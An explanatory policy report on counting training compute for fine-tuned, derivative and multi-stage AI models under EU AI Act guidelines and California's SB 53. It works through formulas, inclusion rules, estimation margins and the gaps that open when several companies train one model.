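# Counting training compute for fine-tuned, derivative and split-run AI models under regulatory thresholds

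## Why modified models are hard for compute thresholds

In AI regulation, a compute threshold is a number of computing operations above which a law presumes that a model needs more oversight. A developer who uses more than that number to train a model takes on extra duties, such as assessing the model's dangers or reporting serious incidents to a public body. The European Union and California both regulate the most advanced models this way. The threshold is easy to apply when one company trains a model from scratch in one long run. But many models are now built from existing ones. Companies keep training their own older models, and other companies download a published model, train it further and release the result under a new name. For these models, someone has to decide which computing operations to count before anyone can tell whether the total exceeds the threshold.

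### How developers make and remake a model

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) spent on training a model, as the relevant rule defines that total. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. FLOPS, or operations per second, measures how fast a chip works, whereas a threshold applies to the total, however long training takes. California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP is ten times the EU's 10^25.

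A language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, used to predict the next token in a text. A token is a word or a piece of one. Pre-training, the first and usually the largest training run, starts from random weights. The computer runs text through the model (the forward pass), compares the prediction with the actual next token, works out how much each weight contributed to the error (the backward pass), and adjusts every weight slightly. After trillions of tokens, the model has its general abilities.

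Developers then continue training the model in smaller runs. Fine-tuning is any further training that changes a trained model's weights, for instance training on a few thousand well-written answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring procedure grades them, and the developer adjusts the weights so that high-scoring attempts become more likely.

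All these stages run on the same arithmetic, so one formula gives a rough count for much of it:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six has a simple origin. In the forward pass each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations, and the backward pass costs about twice as much again. The formula appears in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a non-binding document on which the Commission, the EU's executive, bases its enforcement. One of the worked examples there is a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

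6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

Another model on the same list has only 600 million parameters, but its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, so the count comes to 1.3 × 10^23, more than for the much larger model. The formula suits "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. Companies may use another method if they judge the result accurate to within 30 per cent.

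Training compute is hard to count for modified models because a model's weights are a file that can be copied and shared. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and these are called open weights. Whoever downloads them gets the full result of an expensive pre-training run without having to repeat it. They can fine-tune the model on their own data, average its weights with those of a related model, or use its outputs to train a different model, all on their own machines, where the original developer can't see what they do. The model they start from is the base model, and any copy, modification or combination made from it is a derivative model.

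Some modifications require no training. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a California bill in AGORA's archive of AI legislation, defines "post-training modification" to cover fine-tuning, giving a model access to tools or data, removing its safeguards and combining it with other software. Giving a model a web browser lets it do much more without changing its training compute.

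### Why lawmakers count operations

Lawmakers worry about what a model can do, such as help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. It is hard to base a rule directly on these abilities because, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), people often discover them only after training, or even after release. Developers can estimate compute before training starts, because a large run requires months of planning and reserved chips. The EU therefore requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the 10^25 threshold or of learning that it will. A provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name.

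Compute also tends to rise with ability, and developers can measure it more easily than the quality of their data or methods, a point that *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) takes from earlier work on compute governance. The European Commission adds that training compute combines model size and the amount of data in one number, so regulators can set one threshold instead of two. A high threshold also leaves most companies unaffected, since few can afford a training run that reaches it.

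The Commission treats training compute as an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, not as a measurement of danger. Exceeding the EU's higher threshold creates only a presumption that a model belongs in the top class. The provider may argue that its model is not among the most advanced, and the Commission may place a model below the threshold in the top class. The lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, is not decisive either. In one of the Commission's examples, a model that only transcribes speech stays outside the rules for general-purpose models even though its training took 10^24 FLOP.

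Training-compute thresholds catch a growing number of models, but they can also miss models that reach high ability with less training compute. In 2025, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Out-Law, a legal news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons, that large numbers of models were probably above the threshold already, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that a developer could reach frontier abilities with less compute. According to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, any fixed threshold catches more models every year, and the yearly increase also grows. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the EU threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to changing it. Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that developers can also improve a model's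 abilities by using more compute when it answers, through longer reasoning or repeated attempts, and that a training count leaves this compute out. Ansari still supports thresholds as a first screen, but not as a complete system.

Ansari summarises work by Pistillo and Villalobos, who identified four ways for a developer to reach frontier abilities while staying under a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller pre-trained model, reusing components of existing models, expanding a model, and using a lot of compute when the model answers. The first three start from an existing model. For these, compute may still indicate ability as well as it ever did, if one counts everything that went into the final weights. Regulators need only a rule for calculating that total and a person or company to hold to it.

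### The thresholds in late 2026

| Rule | Threshold | What follows above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | 10^23 FLOP, for models that generate language, or images or video from text | The model normally counts as general-purpose: technical documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk: risk assessment and mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
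| California SB 53 | 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Transparency and incident reports; a published safety framework if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26 operations costing over $100 million | Safety protocol, yearly audits, ability to shut the model down | Vetoed in 2024 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations | Reports to the federal government | Revoked |

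The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). It can now fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Providers that had a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, which matters for modified models because people keep building on old base models for years. The EU amended the Act in 2026 to postpone its rules for high-risk AI systems but kept the 10^25 threshold, which Ansari listed as in force in September 2026.

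California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 and later signed a narrower law (Pho, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) still listed that law, SB 53, among the state's current laws on 17 November 2026. Its threshold may change, because the state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the definition of a frontier model (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier model laws, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares them with California's.

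### Three questions for every counting rule

Suppose a developer pre-trains a base model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP. By the formula, that could mean training 100 billion parameters on about 13.3 trillion tokens. Further training on another 4.2 trillion tokens adds roughly 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The total is 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, 5 per cent above the EU's threshold for systemic risk, although neither run crosses it alone. Whether the finished model counts as above the threshold depends on which operations are counted, which chain of models the total covers, and who is responsible for it.

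Whether the model crosses the threshold depends on which operations are counted. Counting only pre-training gives 8 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. The later operations might also include 6 × 10^23 spent generating training text that the developer kept private, with only the rest spent changing weights. The EU's measure, cumulative training compute, includes the text generation and would give 1.05 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. Counting only operations that change weights would give 9.9 × 10^24, which is below it. Even under the EU's measure, a provider could in good faith report 9 × 10^24, because the EU allows a 30 per cent margin for estimates.

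The compute count depends on whether further training produces a new model or continues the old one. If it produces a new model whose count starts at zero, that model's total is 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a quarter of the EU threshold. If it continues the old model, the total is 1.05 × 10^25. When the work is done by or for a single provider, the European Commission treats everything after the start of the large pre-training run as part of the same model. The developer in this example would therefore cross the threshold four-fifths of the way through the additional training, and would have to notify the Commission as soon as it could foresee this, perhaps before that training began. SB 53 also adds later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original run, but its threshold is ten times higher, so the example falls far below it.

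A model made by merging two others has two training histories, and a student model trained on a teacher's outputs (a technique called distillation) may share no weights with the teacher. It is far from obvious how much of the earlier compute should count toward such a model's total.

Suppose the base developer in this example publishes its weights after the first 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and a different company, which the guidelines call a downstream modifier, does the remaining 2.5 × 10^24. The operations are the same, and the final weights could be identical. The base developer stayed below the threshold and had no say in what followed. The modifier used only a quarter of the threshold and may not know how much compute went into the base model. Its share is about 31 per cent of the base model's compute, just short of the EU's one-third test for when a modifier becomes a provider. The model can therefore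 reach the market with more than 10^25 FLOP behind it and nobody answerable for the total, whereas a single company releasing the same model would face the presumption of systemic risk.

Counting the combined training compute against the modifier would close this gap but create a worse problem, because a small firm that spent a few hundred dollars adapting a base model already above 10^25 FLOP would take on the duties of the laboratory that built it. Counting it all against the base developer is no better, since that developer would be responsible for training it never saw and could not stop.

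Regulators would also have trouble detecting any of this. Ansari's companion paper, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), finds that no existing threshold regime has an independent technical means of checking reported totals, or of detecting developers who avoid a threshold through fine-tuning, distillation or training spread across several reporting entities. Companies report their own figures, and in the two-company case each can truthfully report a total below the threshold.

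## Which operations are counted

The AI Act gives only general guidance on which operations count toward a model's training compute. Recital 111, part of the Act's preamble, includes work meant to make a model more capable "prior to deployment", and its examples are pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. An annex to the European Commission's guidelines defines training compute, lists what to include and exclude, and provides two formulas.

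### Two definitions of training compute

For a general-purpose model without systemic risk, training compute is the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". For a model with systemic risk, or one whose provider must determine whether it has systemic risk, training compute is the cumulative amount used to train it. The Commission's general rule is that this cumulative amount includes all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. This report calls the first total the "update count" and the second, larger total the "cumulative count".

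The 10^23 FLOP threshold applies to the update count and the 10^25 FLOP threshold to the cumulative count, so a model with a low update count can still be in the top class. The provider has to estimate the cumulative count before pre-training begins, so the estimate should include any planned fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

The annex gives no reason for keeping two definitions. One effect is that a company with a small model needs only its training records and can ignore the compute used to produce its data.

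### What the cumulative count includes

Several items on the Commission's list concern work that supports a training run. Synthetic data is training material that a model has produced. A reward model scores another model's attempts during reinforcement learning, and a value function predicts the score of an unfinished attempt. Activations are the intermediate results of the forward pass. A developer can save memory by discarding them and recalculating them during the backward pass.

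| Operations | In the cumulative count? | The Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and other training that changes the weights | Yes | They contribute directly to parameter updates |
| Generating synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, including discarded samples | Yes | The developer needed all the samples to select the best ones |
| Training the existing weights that go into a merged or combined model | Yes | None given |
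| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No | It may be indistinguishable from other public data |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) | No | They are purely diagnostic and do not enhance capabilities |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments with synthetic data | No | They help only through the lessons people learn |
| Training the parent model used in distillation | No | None given |
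| Training reward models, value functions and other auxiliary models | No | None given |
| Recomputing activations | No | None beyond the purpose, saving memory |

The exclusions are examples, and the Commission expects the list to change as the technology does.

The compute used to generate rejected data sometimes counts. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. If the developer generates 100 samples as an experiment, finds the method useless and discards them all, none of it counts. The difference makes sense because the selected samples shaped the model, while the failed experiment only taught the staff something. But it depends on how the developer describes the work. A company that keeps 1 per cent of a poor batch has to count the whole batch, but a company that abandons the batch and starts again with better instructions can treat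 the first attempt as research.

Because the exemption covers public but not private data, a developer can lower its count by publishing its training text. The developer in the earlier example had a cumulative count of 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, including 6 × 10^23 for private training text. If it publishes that text, the total falls to 9.9 × 10^24, just under the threshold, although the model is exactly the same. The Commission's reason for the exemption is that a company that collects text from the internet often cannot tell which parts a model wrote. That reason is sound, but it doesn't apply to a company that produced the text itself and knows where it came from.

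The duty to count private synthetic data also has no exception for data that a provider obtains from others. A provider that buys a private dataset, or collects answers from another company's model, would have to estimate operations run on someone else's machines. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, illustrates the difficulty with UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers from 17 models. Many of those models are closed, and their owners have not disclosed the compute involved.

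The exclusion of auxiliary models is harder to reconcile with the general rule, because reward models clearly contribute to capability. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, which the research institute Epoch AI wrote in 2025 with policy staff from Google DeepMind, cites that year's International Mathematical Olympiad as an example. OpenAI researchers credited their system's gold-medal score partly to reward models and a "universal verifier". Erben and colleagues give a practical argument for the exclusion, which is that nobody can reliably work out how much of an auxiliary model's training contributes to the main model's quality.

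The exclusion as written covers only the compute used to *train* an auxiliary model, so the compute used to *run* one, for instance to score millions of attempts, probably counts under the general rule.

### A reinforcement learning example

Reinforcement learning pulls the two counts apart, because the model has to produce its own training material. Take a model with 100 billion active parameters, meaning parameters that take part in processing each token. It generates 10^12 tokens of attempts at various tasks. Generation needs only the forward pass, at two operations per active parameter per token:

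2 × 10^11 × 10^12 = 2 × 10^23 FLOP

The developer then selects a quarter of the tokens and trains on them, at six operations per parameter per token:

6 × 10^11 × (2.5 × 10^11) = 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP

The update count is 1.5 × 10^23, and the cumulative count is 3.5 × 10^23. The annex has no separate rule for attempts in reinforcement learning, but these attempts fit the description of synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, so the compute used for the rejected three-quarters belongs in the cumulative count.

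The gap grows as the developer discards more of the generated tokens. If the developer keeps a share *f* of them, generating the full set takes 1/(3*f*) times as much compute as training on the tokens kept. Generation adds a third to the training compute if the developer keeps every token and four-thirds if it keeps a quarter. If it keeps a tenth, as in the Commission's example of 100 samples, generation adds more than three times the training compute.

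These amounts are small compared with a pre-training run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP. But if the developer makes the reinforcement learning run ten times as large, the update count for the whole model comes to 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and only the cumulative count, at 1.15 × 10^25, crosses the threshold.

The lower figure is somewhat uncertain because "directly contributing to parameter updates" can be read in more than one way. Erben and colleagues use nearly the same words in their own definition, but they include generation whenever the data depends on the current state of the model, as in reinforcement learning. They let developers exclude computation whose results never feed into an update. On that reading, the total for the example is about 2 × 10^23, which includes the training itself and the compute used to generate the quarter of the data that the developer kept.

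Their case study is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search for each move and only about 10^11 FLOP to train on it. Counting only the training updates would miss more than 99 per cent of the computing that made the program strong. AlphaGo Zero was not a general-purpose model, but language models increasingly learn from their own attempts in a similar way.

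### Two ways to estimate the total

The formula C ≈ 6 × P × D works from a model's architecture, through its parameters (P) and training tokens (D). Providers can instead work from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds that they run, H each chip's peak number of operations per second, and U the average share of that peak that the chips reach. If the number of chips changes during training, the provider calculates the compute for each period separately and adds the results.

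One of the European Commission's worked examples is a language model with a billion parameters, whose developer reported 370,000 hours of use on Nvidia H100 chips, or about 1.33 × 10^9 chip-seconds. Each chip can perform up to 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, and the Commission assumes that it reached half of that, which gives a total of roughly 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The least certain input is the utilisation rate (U), the share of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice. Erben and colleagues put it between 20 and 60 per cent for typical language model training. An error in U changes the total by the same proportion, so a provider who assumes 50 per cent when the chips ran at 40 overstates the total by a quarter.

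The architecture formula ignores the part of the computation that grows with the length of the text, but this makes little difference for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the simple formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation. The choice of P matters far more in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. For these models, Erben and colleagues count only the active parameters, since the others are not used to process that token.

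Both formulas count an operation as one operation whatever its numerical precision. Erben and colleagues find only marginal differences in ability between models trained with the same number of operations at different precisions. A provider using the hardware formula must use the peak speed for the number format it trained with. Training with 8-bit numbers typically runs twice as fast as training with 16-bit numbers, so a provider that enters the 16-bit speed for an 8-bit run reports about half the true figure.

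The Commission's list of exclusions fits the architecture formula better than the hardware one. With the architecture formula, a provider can calculate each stage separately and leave out the stages that don't count. The hardware formula counts everything the chips did, including recomputing activations. If a provider recomputes all of them, each token needs an extra forward pass, so the chips perform eight operations per parameter instead of six, a third more than the rule requires the provider to report.

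Erben and colleagues nonetheless prefer hardware figures as the main basis for regulation, because a cloud company or an outside expert can check them roughly without learning the model's design, which developers treat as a trade secret. They also advise against excluding particular techniques, because operators cannot easily separate several processes running on one chip. The Commission chose a definition closer to what builds capability, but outsiders will find the resulting total harder to check.

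### What the 30 per cent margin allows

The 30 per cent margin applies to the figure a provider reports, and the provider uses its best judgement to decide whether its method is accurate enough. The Commission says it allows the margin because precise numbers are hard to get, especially before training is complete. Providers must also document their assumptions and the uncertainty.

For a reported 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the margin is 2.4 × 10^24 in either direction, so the true total could be anywhere from 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25. The true total could exceed the 10^25 threshold for any reported figure above about 7.7 × 10^24. A provider that reports a figure in this range has followed the estimation rules even if its model's true total is over the threshold.

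The legal presumption still begins at 10^25, not 1.3 × 10^25, despite the margin. A provider whose estimate falls below the threshold must keep monitoring its compute and notify the Commission if the total turns out to be higher. The annex leaves open what happens to a provider that honestly reported 8 × 10^24 and never learned that the real figure was 1.02 × 10^25. The Commission asks for two significant figures in notifications, as in 2.3 × 10^25, which is more precision than the margin can support.

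The 30 per cent margin is also narrow relative to the disagreement between the two formulas. Erben and colleagues compared both estimates for 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with wide variation. If one method gives 8 × 10^24 and the other 1.12 × 10^25, the difference is within the margin only if the provider reports the higher number, because the lower is 29 per cent below the higher but the higher is 40 per cent above the lower.

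Erben and colleagues would require both estimates and use their geometric mean, the square root of their product. Here that gives about 9.5 × 10^24, and both estimates fall within the margin. (The study's annex specifies the harmonic mean instead, which here is only about 1 per cent lower.) The regulator would at least see that the methods disagreed and could ask why. Under the Commission's rule, the provider picks one method and need not run the other.

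### How large post-training has become

The choice of counting rule matters little if nearly all the compute goes into pre-training, as it did when the EU drafted the AI Act. Epoch AI estimates that pre-training then accounted for 90 to 99 per cent of the compute. Estimates for later models vary widely.

| Model | Stage after or alongside pre-training | Size relative to pre-training | Estimate from |
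|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B (Meta) | Supervised fine-tuning | About 1% | Erben and colleagues |
| Tülu 405B (Allen Institute for AI) | Preference training | About 0.001% | Erben and colleagues |
| o1-high (OpenAI) | Reasoning training | Probably under 10% | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning | About 20% | Epoch AI |
| phi-4 (Microsoft) | Generating synthetic data | About 25% | Epoch AI |

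Most of these figures are outsiders' estimates. The Llama figure depends partly on a guess about how many examples Meta processed at a time, and the o1 figure assumes that OpenAI built the model on GPT-4o, which the company has not confirmed. Epoch AI calls phi-4 an extreme case because its developer relied unusually heavily on synthetic data. For DeepSeek-R1, a sister model of R1-Zero, Erben and colleagues write that post-training took about 20 per cent of total compute, which would be 25 per cent of pre-training compute.

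These shares determine which models the counting rule can affect. If post-training adds 1 per cent to pre-training compute, it can push a model over the EU threshold only if pre-training used at least 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP. That minimum falls to about 8.3 × 10^24 if post-training adds 20 per cent, and to 5 × 10^24 if it uses as much compute as pre-training. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training, and could soon make up most of the total. That growth has to slow once reasoning training uses the most compute, but one more tenfold increase was enough to raise it from 10 per cent of pre-training compute to the same level.

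Another problem with simple addition is that some operations improve a model much more than others. R1-Zero's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 10 to 71 per cent over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The score on a set of graduate-level science questions rose from 48 per cent for GPT-4o to 77 per cent for o1-high, although some of that gain came from letting o1-high think for longer before answering. Epoch AI expects that using the same compute for more pre-training would have barely changed GPT-4o's results. Simple addition counts pre-training and reinforcement learning equally, so a model that relies heavily on reinforcement learning can be far more capable than its total suggests.

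Measures based only on pre-training leave out reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. In late 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies pace their progress by pre-training loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that this measure does not depend on reinforcement learning. Cumulative training compute at least includes the compute used for it.

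In December 2026, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 FLOP, and many far less, according to 机器之心's Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) adds that McCandlish confirmed that the figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning. One reply to the post notes that the largest Claude models could have used more, since McCandlish said only "most".

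The statement gives no breakdown, so it doesn't show how large post-training has become. It does put most of the year's Claude models below California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, even with post-training included. The finer counting rules affect the outcome only for models close to a threshold. A model at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, for example, is well above the EU's threshold and well below California's, so no plausible change in how reinforcement learning is counted would move it across either one.

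### Where industry and researchers would draw the line

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, set out its own proposal in an *Issue Brief* before the Commission published its guidelines. The Forum and the Commission agree on several points. Both count operations equally at any precision, and both exclude recomputed activations because these replace stored information without making the model more capable. The Forum also excludes discarded versions of a model, which resembles the Commission's treatment of exploratory research.

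But the brief has no rule for synthetic data, so a company that followed only the brief could leave out a large amount of compute that the EU counts. The brief also allows approximations that together change the total by less than 5 per cent, so a developer could ignore fine-tuning on the scale of Llama 3's but not reinforcement learning on the scale of R1-Zero's.

When a developer combines separately trained models and trains the result further, the Forum treats them as one model and counts all their compute. If a product contains a chatbot and a safety filter that were never trained together, they remain two models, each with its own total. If several variants of one foundation model exceed a threshold, the Forum would have the developer report only the best one in a given period, such as six months.

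Erben and colleagues examine the hard cases in more detail. Their study does not represent the European Commission's position, but the Commission has said that the work of its expert group informed the guidelines. They count a technique unless there is a clear reason to leave it out, and their main disagreement with the final rule concerns synthetic data. They would exclude the compute used to generate any data that could just as well train another model, whether or not the data is public. They argue that such data keeps its value after training, much like a dataset written by people, and that an auditor can rarely tell which model produced it. They also worry about fairness between a company that generates its own data and a competitor that buys it.

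These are good practical arguments, but the Commission could hardly accept them, because recital 111 lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count. Erben and colleagues acknowledge this conflict. The Commission's compromise exempts only public data, so it does not resolve one of their objections. If a provider trains five models on the same private dataset, the annex's wording seems to require counting the compute used to generate that dataset in full for each model.

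To limit paperwork, they would also let developers skip detailed tracking of techniques that together use less than 20 per cent of total compute, unless the regulator asks about a particular one. They argue that errors of this size rarely matter because thresholds distinguish between orders of magnitude. That is reasonable for a model at 3 × 10^25, but less so near the threshold, where a tracked total of 8 × 10^24 with a fifth of the compute left out means a real total of 10^25. Their own example also shows that a technique's share of compute is a poor guide to its importance. Preference training raised Tülu 405B's average benchmark score from 58.2 to 61.2 using roughly a thousandth of a per cent of the original training compute.

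### Computation when the model is in use

None of these totals includes inference, the computation a model performs when it answers a request, although longer reasoning and repeated attempts can improve its answers. Repeated attempts work particularly well in programming and mathematics, where a computer can often check which answer is right.

In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) estimate how far inference compute can replace training compute. Their baseline is a model whose size and amount of training data are balanced to make the best use of its training compute. Using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute than that baseline usually reduces the training compute needed for the same performance by a factor of about 100. General abilities tend to level off after that, but in mathematics and coding, 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more inference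 compute can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times more training compute. They caution that the experiments behind these estimates were not designed to measure compute savings.

They propose converting the extra inference into an equivalent amount of training. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP normally needs about 10^11 FLOP for each token it produces. If the developer raises this to 10^14, a thousandfold increase, the model performs roughly as if its training had used 10^26 FLOP. The authors would then treat it as having crossed the EU threshold, although its actual training compute is only a tenth of the limit. (Their own illustration uses 10^15 and calls it an increase of three orders of magnitude, but it is four.)

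Erben and colleagues would keep inference out of a threshold for developers, because whoever uses the model later often decides whether to run more of it. They would count it only when it is part of training, as in reinforcement learning. Inference is also harder to track. Caputo (2025) observes that large pre-training runs made frontier AI relatively transparent and predictable, since regulators could follow the chips and energy that companies needed. Extra inference can happen on many machines, after release, and in different amounts for different users. Tools raise the same problem, and Epoch AI gives the example of Claude Code, which makes Anthropic's models much better at programming.

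Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that the compute needed to run the smaller model limits how attractive this is as a way around the rules. By their figures, a balanced model trained with 10^26 FLOP needs about 10^12 FLOP per token, so the smaller model with its thousandfold increase needs around a hundred times as much. After about 10^12 tokens, or a billion answers of a thousand tokens each, the extra compute equals the roughly 10^26 FLOP saved in training. A company with a popular chatbot would reach that point and might as well have trained the larger model, but a small group that needs a few thousand very good answers on one subject would stay far below it.

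## Several runs by one developer: running totals and deliberate splitting

Once a regulator has settled which operations count, it has to decide which training runs to add together. Companies often train a model in stages for ordinary business reasons, but a company can also split training to keep each stage below a threshold. A running total handles both cases, provided it is clear when the total starts and whose runs belong in it.

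### The EU's running total

The EU's total starts with what the European Commission calls the large pre-training run. Any smaller experimental runs before it are not part of the model's lifecycle. All later development by or for the provider belongs to the same model, even after release, so a new version number doesn't reset the count. The Commission chose this broad definition because companies develop models step by step, through techniques such as distillation and merging, and it is hard to say where one model ends and the next begins.

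Suppose a company plans to pre-train a model with 7 × 10^24 FLOP and then use another 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP for reinforcement learning. Before pre-training starts, it estimates a total of 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so it has nothing to report yet, but it must keep tracking its actual and expected compute for as long as the model exists.

Six months after release, the company approves another reinforcement learning run of 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which will bring the total to 1.1 × 10^25. Under the AI Act, the company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the threshold (see the Commission's *Article 52* page). Those two weeks probably start the day it approves the run, although the model crosses the threshold only three-fifths of the way through. The Commission interprets "known" broadly and expects a notification once the provider can foresee that crossing is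 reasonably likely. If the crossing is a surprise, the two weeks start when it happens.

The notification must include the estimated compute and the method behind the estimate. Providers submit it through EU SEND, a secure online platform, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The heavier duties, such as risk assessment, begin when the model actually meets the threshold. A provider that contests the classification must still carry out those duties while the Commission considers its argument. If the Commission agrees, the duties end. The provider must notify again if the facts behind that decision change substantially, as they could after another large training run.

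A provider that fails to notify the Commission gains little if the Commission finds out, because the Commission can then place the model in the top class itself and fine the provider. The duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, not from the Commission's decision. The Commission's AI Office prefers to learn about a model's training through informal "technical compliance dialogues", according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Since August 2026 it can also demand information and access to the model.

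The guidelines don't address how to count compute when a provider develops several versions of one base model. A provider might pre-train a base with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, then spend 1.5 × 10^24 on a version for programming and another 1.5 × 10^24 on a version for medicine. Counted separately, each version totals 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP. If all later development counts toward one model, the total is 1.1 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. The lower figure makes more sense, because the provider only has to count compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, and the medical training contributes nothing to the programming version.

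Recital 111 of the AI Act refers to activities that enhance a model "prior to deployment", so a provider could argue that nothing it does after the first release counts towards the threshold. It could then easily avoid the threshold by releasing an early version and doing most of the training later. The Commission's reading prevents this and fits the recital if each new version has its own deployment, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle whether that reading is correct.

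### California's clause

California's SB 53 addresses the same problem. According to AGORA's copy of the law, the compute used for a frontier model covers the "original training run" as well as any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other significant changes that the developer later makes to a "preceding foundation model". A foundation model is one with broad training data and a wide range of uses.

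A developer that trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP is below California's threshold of 10^26. If the same developer later spends 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP on reinforcement learning, the total is:

9 × 10^25 + 1.5 × 10^25 = 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP

The improved model is a frontier model, although the second run alone used only 15 per cent of the threshold. Its running total crossed the threshold two-thirds of the way through that run.

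The developer's status can change earlier. A frontier developer is a person who has trained a frontier model, or started to, and who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to cross the threshold. A company that plans both runs from the start is therefore a frontier developer as soon as it begins the first, while a company that decides on the second run a year later becomes one only when it makes that decision. An outsider would have trouble telling the two apart, because the difference depends on what each intended.

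SB 53 has no equivalent of the EU's two-week notice. The developer must publish a transparency report by the time it makes the improved model available to others, and it must report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. Large developers also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their frontier models internally. The state may not learn that a smaller developer's model has crossed the threshold until the model is released.

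### When another company does the second run

The clause is harder to apply if a different company takes the model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and adds 2 × 10^25. The result appears to be a frontier model, because the combined total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the clause does not require the same developer to have done the "original training run". It is less clear whether the second company is a frontier developer, because that definition depends on how much compute "the person has used".

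On a narrow reading, neither company is a frontier developer. The second company used 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the threshold, and the company that trained the base model used 9 × 10^25, which is also below it. The model would then be a frontier model without a frontier developer, so nobody would have to publish a transparency report or report incidents.

On a broad reading, the second company has to include the original run in its own total, because the definition of a frontier developer refers to the "technical specifications" for a frontier model, and these include the sentence about the original run. Its total would then be 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, making it a frontier developer. But so would any business that fine-tuned a base model already above 10^26 FLOP, however little compute it used.

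Commentators disagree about which reading is right. In *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, Curl (2025) calls the position of companies that build on open-weight models unclear, but thinks the statute seems to count the base model's compute. If it does, neither a company that fine-tunes one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models nor a regulator can calculate the total, because Alibaba has not disclosed the compute used to train them. Counting the base model's compute could also bring in companies the legislature probably didn't have in mind. Curl gives the example of Airbnb, which uses Qwen extensively and might qualify if it fine-tuned the model for customer service. That assumes the total would exceed 10^26, which nobody outside Alibaba can confirm. If the base model's compute doesn't count, companies such as Cursor, which makes a programming tool, could fine-tune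 an open-weight model and release something close to the frontier with little oversight.

Curl proposes counting all the compute behind a model but limiting the term "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business. This definition would cover Google but not Airbnb. Curl suggests that California's Department of Technology could make the change, but under SB 53 the department can only recommend that the legislature make it.

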